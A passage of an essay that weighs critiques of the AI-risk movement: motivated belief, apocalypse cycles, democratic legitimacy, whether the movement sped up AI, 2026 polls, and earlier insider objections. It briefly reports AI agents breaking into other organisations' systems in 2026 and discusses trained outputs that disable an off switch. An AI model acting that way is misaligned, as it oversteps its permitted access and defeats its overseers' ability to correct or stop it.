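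One critic called Valentine's post a fully general counterargument, since Valentine could have told a Red Sox fan that caring about baseball was an addiction too. The post would also be hard to answer if he treated every disagreement as a symptom. Another reader suggested making the claim testable by listing a dozen signs of the pattern and counting how many people had each one. A stronger test would follow anxious believers through treatment. If they became calmer and gave AI catastrophe a much lower probability without hearing new arguments, fear had probably been supporting their belief.

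An EA Forum writer who gave up plans to work on AI safety, but did not announce leaving the movement, describes a different need, for "cosmic significance". The writer was good at mathematics and computer science, which already offered money, respect and enjoyable work. Helping to save the universe would provide the one thing missing, and the writer came to see this as a strong motive for believing that the danger was real.

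The same writer thinks the language used to describe AI misleads people. "Self-driving car" suggests a sensible driver who will work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, whereas "pre-driven car" suggests a machine that follows its makers' rules and fails clumsily when they have overlooked something. The writer rewrote arguments for AI risk without words that imply agency and found none that was still convincing.

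This is a good exercise that exposes some careless arguments, but the main worry remains. A program adjusts a network until its outputs score well in tests. In other conditions, the outputs that score well by the same measure may include commands that disable the off switch. This description doesn't assume that the network has intentions. OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, whether we call them agents or fitted models.

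The writer also suggests that people overestimate small risks because of how they write numbers. They give the number of possible future lives as a power of ten but probabilities as percentages, so a probability with thirty zeros after the decimal point looks absurd. The writer thinks there is a good case that AI safety work has less than a 1 in 10^50 chance of being effective, but calls the draft defending this number very rough.

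A probability as small as 10^-50 is very hard to justify. Suppose the writer allows a one-in-a-million chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong, and thinks that in that case the work would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being effective. The overall chance that the work is effective is then at least one in a billion, which is 10^41 times the writer's figure.

If fear or vanity fully explains why someone believes in AI risk, their belief shouldn't count as evidence. But excluding such people may hardly change how much evidence the community's agreement provides. If the correlation between believers' judgments is 0.1, a thousand believers count for about ten independent people, and 500 still count for about 9.8. The agreement becomes much weaker evidence only if emotional needs explain the beliefs of the few people everyone else defers to, and other members' testimony can't establish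 that.

### Apocalypses that did not arrive

Landau-Taylor thinks there is no good argument for any date for AGI. He has also tried to explain why people expect technology to destroy them. His Palladium article *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes him as someone who studies society and industry and does not mention his years around the rationalist community.

He finds no widespread fear that technology would destroy civilisation until after the First World War, when people began to expect that new weapons would do so. Nuclear explosions, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming later took their turn, and AI is the latest. He thinks that each fear develops in much the same way:

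1. Researchers describe something that would end civilisation if it became extreme enough, and they are usually right about that.
2. Some of them paint a vivid picture of it happening within a decade or two, using weaker assumptions that they openly admit.
3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the picture without the caveats.
4. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

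In his view, the error is to move from "possible" to "soon" without a good reason. For example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the world assumed a "relatively unrealistic path" because that path was simpler to analyse. *AI 2027*, a popular scenario, had to add a note explaining that its authors' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2032.

Landau-Taylor accepts that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and that technology has become more destructive since 1918. So his history is an argument about how sceptical to be before looking at the details. It supports less scepticism than he suggests, partly because the first of these fears followed a real change, a war in which industrial weapons killed people on a scale that nobody alive had seen.

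Some of the later predictions may also have failed because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor says that filters, waste treatment and substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals largely solved the pollution problem, and that most wealthy countries made such improvements compulsory in the 1970s. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm afterwards. A list of past predictions also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it.

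Even without these allowances, the record doesn't justify a very low estimate. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance that the next prediction will come true after a run of failures, when you have no idea beforehand how often such predictions do. After *n* failures, it gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2). Eight fears come before AI on Landau-Taylor's list, so the rule gives 10 per cent, twice Carlsmith's original estimate. Someone may have good reasons to start lower, but those reasons would have to come from outside this record.

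If an appetite for doom explains fear of AI, the fear should follow publicity more closely than technical progress. Fear spread after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but that doesn't show which of the two it followed, because ChatGPT both attracted wide publicity and showed that AI had improved. A long pause in progress would be a better test, because people who had been following the evidence should move their forecasts later, while those who mainly wanted an apocalypse would probably start predicting a different one.

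If this explanation is right, much of the public's fear of AI is almost no evidence that AI is dangerous. The explanation gives less reason to discount the specialists, because by Landau-Taylor's own account the most careful of them keep their caveats.

### Worried outsiders and motives for reassurance

Community membership cannot easily explain why some people who never joined either community worry about AI. In the 1960s, decades before LessWrong existed, the mathematician Jack Good described how a machine that improved itself could leave human intelligence far behind. Present-day examples include Hinton and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has written a book about losing control of AI. If members defer to one another so much that a thousand of them count as only ten independent people, then ten scientists who had examined the question separately would count as much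 as the whole community.

Few outsiders are entirely independent of the field, however. Russell's research centre is one of nine organisations that advise the Survival and Flourishing Fund on disputed grants, and many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing with bringing them into the field. Transformer also reports that until recently most academics dismissed people who worried about existential risk from AI as a fringe group. If outsiders' concern counts as evidence, so do that earlier dismissal and the views of scientists who still disagree. Outsiders' concern is better evidence against the ideological and religious explanations than against deference, because someone can defer to a writer without joining a movement.

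People also have motives to dismiss the risk. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. A former employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Companies can also profit from talk of danger by presenting themselves as the responsible builders who have to build advanced AI first. So a company's statements about risk are weak evidence for or against it.

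Some of this money is now entering AI safety. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, to give $250 million in 2026, which would make it the second-largest funder on the list. If Cremer is right that researchers adapt to their donors, some of them may become less willing to criticise OpenAI. Coefficient has tried to avoid a similar conflict. By default it now donates its stakes in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so it doesn't profit from the firms its policy grants affect.

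Emotional needs can also lead people to avoid the subject. One LessWrong reader who replied to Valentine had been terrified of death, and of the eventual end of the universe, from the age of five. The terror eased about five years later, mostly because the reader had learned to choose not to think about it. An adult who finds the thought of an AI catastrophe unbearable can do the same.

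## Objections to who decides and to what the movement has done

The legitimacy objection is that being right about AI does not entitle people to decide for everyone else how much danger to accept, or what to give up to reduce it. Cremer and Kemp (2021) raise it in *Democratising Risk* against the whole field that studies existential risk. Other critics raise a conduct objection, that the movement has already made AI more dangerous.

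### Rare values and growing influence

Cremer and Kemp call the field's dominant way of thinking the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, so they count the creation of more happy people as a gain. Strong longtermists think that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever we expect to be best for the very distant future. Cremer and Kemp then argue as follows:

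1. The usual definitions of existential risk depend on these values.
2. Few people hold them.
3. Those who do have growing influence over governments.
4. Nobody knows which moral theory is right, so it is dangerous to let so few people decide on humanity's behalf.
5. Researchers should therefore study extinction separately from the question of what future would be ideal, and put their policy proposals to public deliberation.

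The definitions of existential risk carry values. Bostrom defined an existential risk as a threat either to the survival of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or to its potential for desirable development. His list of existential catastrophes includes failing to reach technological maturity, meaning roughly the greatest possible control over nature. The list would therefore include a billion years in which people lived sustainably and as equals but developed little new technology, along with a nuclear war that killed everyone.

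In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines existential risk more neutrally, as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. He suggests that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't tell whether we have protected our potential until we know what it is. They also think Ord's picture of the future is still techno-utopian, because his last chapter dwells on settling space.

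Their evidence that these values are rare is thin. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. Total utilitarians are a subset of that group. The 760 respondents to a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association had a median age in the early thirties, and 90 per cent were men.

The first figure is about philosophers, and Cremer and Kemp themselves say philosophers have no consensus on moral theory, so a rival theory might look just as unusual. The second describes people who joined an association and doesn't show how many others share their ideas. Cremer and Kemp say nobody knows how much of the public would accept transhumanism's premises. Neither survey asked people who work on AI risk what they believe. Few people probably hold all three views at once, but the paper doesn't measure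 how few. Cremer and Kemp also accept that a rare view can be true.

For AI, the definition matters mainly to Carlsmith's premise 6, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. A transhumanist who cares about intelligent life in general might count a civilisation of happy machines as a success. Someone who cares about the people alive now probably wouldn't, and should raise the premise's probability from Carlsmith's 95 per cent towards 100. That would raise his overall estimate from 5.1 per cent to about 5.4. Rejecting techno-utopian values therefore gives no reason to think AI is less dangerous.

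Cremer and Kemp support their claim about influence with British and international examples. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had referred to Ord, a report by the UN Secretary-General had mentioned existential risks, and a think tank called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was passing researchers' advice to the British government. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) adds an American example. Jason Matheny, a longtime effective altruist who once worked at Bostrom's institute, became head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million for work on AI governance, which Matheny could spend at his discretion.

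These examples show that the field can get its views heard, but not that it decides policy. The case for wider participation doesn't depend on how powerful the field already is, though. Cremer and Kemp think every moral theory recommends something that most people would find plainly wrong. The techno-utopian approach, for instance, could recommend sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a vast future in space. Cremer and Kemp think ordinary citizens would almost certainly refuse, so asking them protects everyone against a theory's worst mistakes.

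### A reason for stricter limits on AI

Cremer and Kemp criticise Ord for being too willing to let people build AGI. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six and considered AI the largest contributor, although he called it "the most speculative case for a major risk" in his book. Yet he recommended research into aligned AGI instead of delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience made a similar recommendation to British policymakers.

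The usual justification is that nobody can stop a useful technology, so the best plan is to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, an approach called differential technological development. Cremer and Kemp ask why it should be easier to fine-tune the speed of many connected technologies worldwide than to ban one of them. They point out that researchers are often willing to stop dangerous work in biology. They suspect that researchers treat AI differently because they want it, since advanced AI is central to the techno-utopian future and experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not.

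Their example of successful restraint is a 1976 convention against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research on it. This shows that countries can give up a military technology, but it is weaker evidence that they could give up AI, which many companies and customers want for ordinary work.

Cremer and Kemp also think the field gives AI priority over better-documented dangers partly because nobody can yet rule out the speculative ways it might kill everyone. They warn that researchers who look for one hazard capable of killing everybody "will end up writing science fiction". They would prefer to assess how hazards combine with each other and with society's weaknesses. That method might lower the priority of AI compared with climate change, but it might also reveal dangers that Carlsmith's six premises leave out, such as an AI failure during a war or a pandemic.

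The legitimacy objection is not itself a reason to lower estimates of the risk. Someone who accepts the objection could want much tougher limits on AI than Ord did, because the people who would bear the risk never agreed to it.

### What a majority would fund

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to submit their proposals to citizens' assemblies, in which a varied group of ordinary people hear evidence and debate before making a recommendation. They also want a wider range of people in the field, which they expect to make its conclusions more accurate.

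People with different backgrounds tend to make different mistakes. If the errors of a thousand similar experts have a correlation of 0.1, the group is equivalent to about ten independent people. A more varied group of a hundred, with a correlation of 0.02, is equivalent to about 34. The varied group would be the better guide unless its members' individual errors were typically more than 1.8 times as large as the experts'.

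However, voting magnifies any mistake that most voters share. If 1,001 people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but if each has a 45 per cent chance, it will be wrong just as often. One EA Forum reader made this point about bias and cited independent central banks as an undemocratic arrangement that seems to produce better decisions.

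Another reader, who defended the paper against several criticisms, still thought that its methods would be disastrous for funding. Some donors back long shots, hoping that a few large successes will make up for many failures. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of success and would be worth thirty times its cost if it worked. On average it is worth three times its cost, but a panel voting on whether it will succeed should reject it unanimously. Neglected problems face a similar difficulty, because a problem that most people already thought urgent probably wouldn't be neglected.

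The reader who had mentioned central banks also expected a global assembly to cut spending on AI safety and on guarding against engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Someone replied that this was only an intuition, and that if effective altruists couldn't persuade a random group of people who had heard the evidence, they should consider whether their own reasoning was wrong.

The point about long shots is a good reason not to let a majority control every grant, but a much weaker reason to leave public policy to a few experts. A donor who funds unpopular research imposes little on anyone else, whereas a law that halts AI, or a government's decision to let companies race, affects everyone. In their paper, Cremer and Kemp mostly ask for deliberation about policy, though Cremer also wanted members of the movement to have more control over its money.

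Another reply is that people don't need to share Bostrom's values to oppose extinction. Cremer and Kemp accept this, saying that most people would probably agree that humanity should avoid extinction, and that disagreement begins with which futures are worth protecting and what people should give up for them. So the objection has little force against someone who merely says that AI might kill everyone and that this would be bad, but much more against someone who then decides alone what to do about it.

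### How the field received the paper

Cremer announced the paper in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. She wrote that she and Kemp had produced 28 versions and received feedback from more than twenty reviewers. They chose about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. She thought the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism.

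Several funders replied under the post to the fear that donors would punish Cremer and Kemp for publishing. MacAskill offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, and the head of EA Funds, one of the movement's grant-makers, said it was also interested in doing so. Another person wrote that whoever had warned Cremer and Kemp about angry funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy. Such assurances are easy to give, and a record of grants to critics would be better evidence. But Cremer and Kemp had said they didn't know whether the fears were justified, so nobody had shown that funders were punishing dissent.

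In the thread's most detailed criticism, a reader said that the paper covered too much and often asserted claims with a citation or two instead of arguing for them. The reader also complained that it never explained the case for differential technological development and ignored the difficulty of including future generations in a democracy. The second omission matters because an assembly of living people could vote to take risks that mostly fall on their descendants. But a small group of philosophers who speak for future people has no mandate from them either.

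Cremer and Kemp ask why people who value freedom or equality should dread a future without industry. Another reader objected that almost half of all children might die young in such a future. People who have never heard of transhumanism would also want to avoid that, so the line between techno-utopian values and ordinary ones isn't always where Cremer and Kemp draw it.

The controversy did not keep the paper out of academic print. It reappeared in 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

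### What the public wants

Writing in 2021, Cremer and Kemp had little evidence of what ordinary people wanted done about advanced AI. They cited surveys that found little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change, and inferred that citizens are often more cautious than their governments.

Polls have since given them some support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, while about 60 per cent of people supported a call for a six-month pause. In October 2025, before the agent incidents of the following summer, the demand for a pause still came mainly from activists and researchers. That autumn, tens of thousands of people signed a statement asking for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that developers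 could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes that condition and proposes a treaty to enact the ban. The signatories wanted the public's consent as well as safety, which is close to what Cremer and Kemp had wanted.

Three American polls from September and October 2026 are more detailed. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten adults think keeping AI under human control should be a government priority. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent of respondents to that survey thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent too slow. About three quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

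CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Respondents wanted to slow AI down, though very few wanted to stop it completely, and they tended not to trust companies to manage it by themselves.

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll that asked about particular dangers:

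| Possible result of AI's growth | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humanity goes extinct | 33% |

These answers make it less likely that democratic control would mean ignoring the danger from AI. They also suggest that a public assembly would spend more of the money on security and jobs. They are not evidence about how likely extinction is, since most respondents have presumably not studied the question, and "high risk" could mean 5 per cent to one person and 50 per cent to another.

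Most people in the CBS survey thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow down. Both can happen only if China slows down too. The hardest choice is what to do if China refuses. A citizens' assembly could ask its members about this, whereas a poll usually records the two wishes separately. The polls also surveyed only Americans, while Cremer and Kemp wanted to know what people all over the world would choose.

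### The charge that the movement sped up AI

Landau-Taylor objects that people who feared AI have spent two decades bringing it closer. He argues that they inspired ambitious people to build superintelligence by telling everyone it was possible and immensely powerful. A year earlier, Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) made a similar charge, saying that some of those who warn of extinction are among the AI industry's biggest champions.

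His evidence is a history of three companies:

- **DeepMind.** Its first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, another of the rationalists' main donors, was also an important early investor.
- **OpenAI.** Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, and months later they were among OpenAI's founders. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined the board.
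- **Anthropic.** Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to start it in 2021 and gave ideas about alignment as a reason. FTX soon invested $500 million.

Landau-Taylor adds that effective altruist conferences invited the leaders of AI companies to speak and recruit from 2015, and that the movement began to turn against the companies publicly only in 2022. In 2013, he writes, he asked two leading rationalists whether their warnings might encourage people to build the kind of AI they feared. Both agreed that this was plausible, but neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk. A LessWrong reader who helps run the campaign group PauseAI disputed much of the essay but thought its history was generally accurate.

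The movement contributed money, people and ideas, but the history doesn't show how much later AI would have arrived without them. Neural networks, fast chips and rich technology companies would have existed anyway, and another investor might have paid for DeepMind. Leaders of the movement have said they regret their part in launching these companies, which suggests they think it mattered, but they may not know how much.

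A defender can also argue that if someone is going to build AGI, it should be someone who worries about it. This is a good argument if a careful company replaces a careless one, but an extra competitor gives the others another reason to hurry. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, which had also begun with promises of safety, and OpenAI kept going after they left, so Anthropic became an additional competitor.

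The movement also paid for much of the research on alignment, so its total effect could have been good or bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this research lowered the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points but the movement brought dangerous AI forward by three years. Overall, the movement reduced the risk by half a point if each lost year of preparation adds half a point, but increased it by one point if each lost year adds a full point. JWS's worry about cluelessness, that nobody can tell whether safety work helps more than it hurts, is hard to dismiss here.

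Landau-Taylor sees no reason to think AGI is coming soon. If he is right, speeding up AI development has probably done little of the harm that the movement fears. The charge is most damaging if the movement is right about AI, because then it helped to create the danger it described. A person can therefore accept the charge and still accept all six of Carlsmith's premises.

### Whether delay would help

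Landau-Taylor also thinks the movement's current plan will fail. Many of its members want to slow AI down to "buy time", but he says they can't explain why people would use the time well. In his view, American government has been getting worse for decades, so delaying AGI by five or ten years would leave it to less competent officials. He would rather people improved governments, universities and companies in general, which would help whenever AGI arrived and even if it never did.

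Several LessWrong readers replied that he had misunderstood what the time was for, because they wanted it mainly for technical alignment research, and technical knowledge accumulates even while institutions decline. An EA Forum reply to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* gives another reason to want more time. Its writer agrees that safety leaders have made poor decisions, including the badly executed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But the writer expects dangerous AI to cause smaller accidents first, and thinks slower development would give people longer to learn from them. The agent incidents of 2026 fit that expectation, since companies paused some work and changed their safeguards afterwards.

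These replies answer much of the objection. Landau-Taylor says that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and that institutions alternately improve and decay. If so, a delay is still worth something as long as research continues, even if its effect on institutions is unknown. It would be harmful only if institutions declined faster than knowledge grew, and he offers no way to compare the two. His doubts count more against a pause that also stopped safety research, or one during which companies prepared to race as soon as it ended.

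He also expects that if activists convince American leaders that AI is too powerful for private companies, the leaders will organise its development themselves, probably for the military, and employ the same researchers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is more hopeful, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium as they come to see uncontrolled AI as more harmful.

Events have not yet properly tested either view. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposes slowing down because China might gain an advantage. He seems to believe that AI is powerful but not that it is very dangerous. This somewhat supports Landau-Taylor's view that people who hear the movement's message often act only on the part about power.

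### The danger of emergency measures

Cremer and Kemp fear that governments could take the warnings seriously and use them as an excuse to claim emergency powers, which leaders often keep afterwards. The Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. The threat of nuclear war led to great secrecy and a system in which the president alone can order a nuclear attack. Governments could use a threat to the whole species to justify even more extreme measures.

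Such powers may not make people safer. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers accounted for the size and severity of each disaster. The provisions may not have caused the deaths, since badly prepared governments might both use more of them and lose more lives. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that drastic measures work.

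Cremer and Kemp's main example from the field is Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the idea that some future invention could let a small group destroy civilisation. Bostrom discusses a system in which everyone would wear cameras and microphones and officials would watch for dangerous activity. Some readers treat this as a thought experiment. Cremer and Kemp answer that he published it in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications, and that an aspiring autocrat could use it whatever Bostrom intended.

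This warning complicates their own position, because they would like governments to consider banning dangerous technologies, and someone has to enforce a ban. Landau-Taylor thinks a lasting ban on advanced AI would need more and more surveillance, because as programmers learned to do more with the same hardware, officials would have to restrict less and less powerful computers. Eventually they would have to confiscate machines that people already owned.

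How serious the problem is depends largely on what it takes to build dangerous AI. If it takes an enormous data centre, inspectors could watch a small number of buildings and leave everyone else alone. If an ordinary office is enough, enforcement would be much more intrusive. The proposed treaty against premature superintelligence might last for decades. Its drafters concede that it would create some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the present course is riskier. Nobody has measured either risk, so Cremer and Kemp have a good case for asking the public before anyone accepts one to reduce the other.

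### The calls to slow down in 2026

By September 2026, some leaders of the competing AI companies were asking for the race to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. ANI reported that Altman agreed and that Musk posted "Dario is right". According to Reuters, OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation three days before Amodei's essay appeared.

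Some employees took a greater personal risk. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned before his equity had vested and warned that AI could kill all humans. KSAT reported that current and recently departed staff of AI companies were among the witnesses at a New York City Council hearing in October on the dangers of AI.

These calls are some evidence against the charge that the movement achieved nothing by getting close to the companies. If the companies' leaders had never heard the arguments for AI risk, they might have treated the summer's incidents as ordinary security failures. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta does not appear in Landau-Taylor's history, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. But a handful of executives is too small a sample to show that the movement's influence explains the difference, and Meta had also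 delayed a model over safety concerns.

The calls also support Landau-Taylor, because a company that could safely slow down alone would have less need to ask its rivals to do the same. Anthropic committed on its own to only one of Amodei's three proposals, the evaluators, and Altman promised to match that. Evaluators may find dangers that lead a company to stop, but their presence alone doesn't slow it down.

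Executives may have other motives for asking for regulation. Rules that are expensive to follow could protect large companies from smaller competitors, and a warning about a product's power can also advertise it. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity because it apparently cost him money, though a sincere person can still be wrong about the risk. The companies' support for regulation will be more convincing if they maintain it when a bill would delay their own next model.

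The White House has responded by letting the companies regulate themselves. At the end of September, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a voluntary accord, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". If the executives agreed on a pace for AI development, a few unelected people would again decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Respondents to the CBS poll wanted companies and the government to share that responsibility.

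## Which objections insiders had already made

Insiders published most of the former members' objections first, often several years earlier. To compare dates, this section counts two objections as the same if they dispute the same claim for the same reason. For example, Jessica Taylor and Bouchard both give reasons to doubt early dates for AGI, but their objections are different. Taylor thinks people forecast early dates because they are rewarded for it, while Bouchard thinks AGI is far off because current systems lack six abilities. Repeating an old objection with better evidence adds to it but does not make it a new one.

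A looser rule for matching objections would leave former members with almost no original ones, because nearly every critic says that believers are overconfident. The dates are also uncertain, because much of the early argument took place in private or in comments that few people now read, and the earliest statement that can be found may not be the first. Goertzel, for instance, was disagreeing with Yudkowsky inside the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) in the early 2000s, before LessWrong or effective altruism existed.

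### Hanson on sudden takeovers

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would soon overpower everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools all help to improve one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself until it can enter most industries and dominate them. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

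The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small group of AI systems should be any different.

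Yudkowsky replied that it matters how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources and design. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. In a comment under *Whence your abstractions*, Hanson recommended the concepts of growth economics because thousands of researchers had checked them over decades. His reason resembles the later complaint that nobody can test Yudkowsky's theory, though a theory may be testable even if nobody has tested it yet.

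Hanson became a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, but whether he was an insider in 2008 is debatable. Neither effective altruism nor the rationalist movement had taken shape, and he was Yudkowsky's opponent in this debate from the start. His objection is strongest against versions of the AI risk argument in which one system overtakes the rest of the world, and it barely affects Carlsmith's version.

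### Karnofsky on the Singularity Institute

In a blog post, GiveWell (2010) called the risks from AI enormous but did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors. Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of GiveWell, explained why in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. He was an insider in effective altruism but not at the institute.

Karnofsky had three main objections to the institute's argument. The first makes AI look more dangerous. The institute hoped to develop a theory of "Friendly" goals that would make a very powerful AI safe. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if the institute succeeded and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checked the proof. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares argued similarly in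 2025 that engineers' methods would have to work on the first try.

Karnofsky's second objection was that an AI doesn't have to be an agent. Google Maps scores routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive anyone there, and it has no reason to trick its user. He thought a very capable AI could work the same way, and that the institute was encouraging people to build agents, which he considered more dangerous. Parts of this argument had already appeared in his exchange with the donor Jaan Tallinn, which GiveWell (2011) published.

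In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky answered that an AI built on the wrong mathematics would go wrong in much the same way whether people called it a tool or an agent, though he allowed that there might be some difference in safety. A system administrator replied from practice that once a program reliably answered a question, they routinely gave it the power to act on the answer with as little human input as possible. AI companies have since done much the same with chatbots, and in 2026 some of the resulting agents broke into other organisations' systems. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents was sound, but as Carlsmith argues in premise 2, people have strong incentives to build agents anyway.

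The third objection was that the institute's story was "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears", meaning that many separate things had to be true. The story seemed to need a sudden jump to AGI, but specialised programs might first change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. Developers might also make an AI helpful simply by making it intelligent, since they often judge a program's intelligence by whether it does what they want. Karnofsky thought it over 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical.

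His criticism of the institute itself anticipated several later objections about process. He wrote that its supporters believed they were unusually rational without having the achievements to show it, and that they often blamed disagreement on other people's inferior reasoning. He also thought the institute was too selective, hiring and listening to people who shared its preconceptions. A 2009 theft of $118,803, more than a fifth of the institute's budget that year, also bothered him. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, generally agreed that the complaints were correct or that the institute had not clearly answered them.

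Many supporters had told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation when the stakes were so high. He rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's mugging and pointed out that Yudkowsky also rejected it. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for some time he had thought this was his main disagreement with most of the institute's supporters.

He later co-founded Open Philanthropy, which became the largest funder of work on AI risk, so his critique did not shut him out of the movement. However, he had never denied that AI was dangerous, and he already thought reducing existential risk was a promising cause.

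### Kuhn, Garfinkel and the shifting case

Ben Kuhn's *A critique of effective altruism* (2013) criticised the movement as a whole. An interview, *Ben Kuhn on the effective altruist movement*, describes him as a co-president of Harvard's effective altruism group. He was attempting what Bostrom calls a "hypothetical apostasy", in which people write the strongest case they can against something they believe.

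In *A critique of effective altruism*, Kuhn thought effective altruists often chose whichever acceptable option suited them and then found reasons for it. He complained that most members had similar backgrounds, and he expected growth to make the movement slower to change its mind, because people who join through social pressure take longer to respond to evidence. None of these criticisms were about AI, and he suggested that preventing existential risks might do more good than the health charities many members supported. One reader, Vaniver, thought Kuhn was only asking the movement to be more like itself. Kuhn later added a note saying he had settled for more moderate criticisms.

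In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at one of the movement's own conferences, Garfinkel (2018) examined the argument about AI. He was clearly an insider, since he was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute when he was interviewed on the same subject in 2020. He began by distinguishing how important AI will be from how much anyone can influence it. The Industrial Revolution transformed the world, but an Englishman in 1780 could probably have done little to steer its long-run effects. Showing that AI will transform the world therefore doesn't show that anyone can usefully shape the result now.

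Garfinkel then turned to the claim that an AI accident could derail civilisation. The published case consisted mostly of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, and most of it predated the recent rise of deep learning. Developers shape a system's behaviour while it is learning, whereas in the standard story a system first becomes extremely capable and then receives a simple goal, such as making paperclips. Developers had also trained systems to do things that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces, and Garfinkel couldn't see why human preferences would be so much harder to learn.

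Garfinkel also suspected that people liked the subject partly because it was fun to talk about and surprised outsiders. He warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a reply to the talk, complained that nobody qualified to refute the argument was making a serious attempt.

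None of this led Garfinkel to reject the cause. He estimated that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on AI safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind, and he thought the area was far more promising than most. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) interviewed him at length in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. 80,000 Hours summarised him as supporting the field's expansion but concerned that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny, given the money and careers people had committed because of them.

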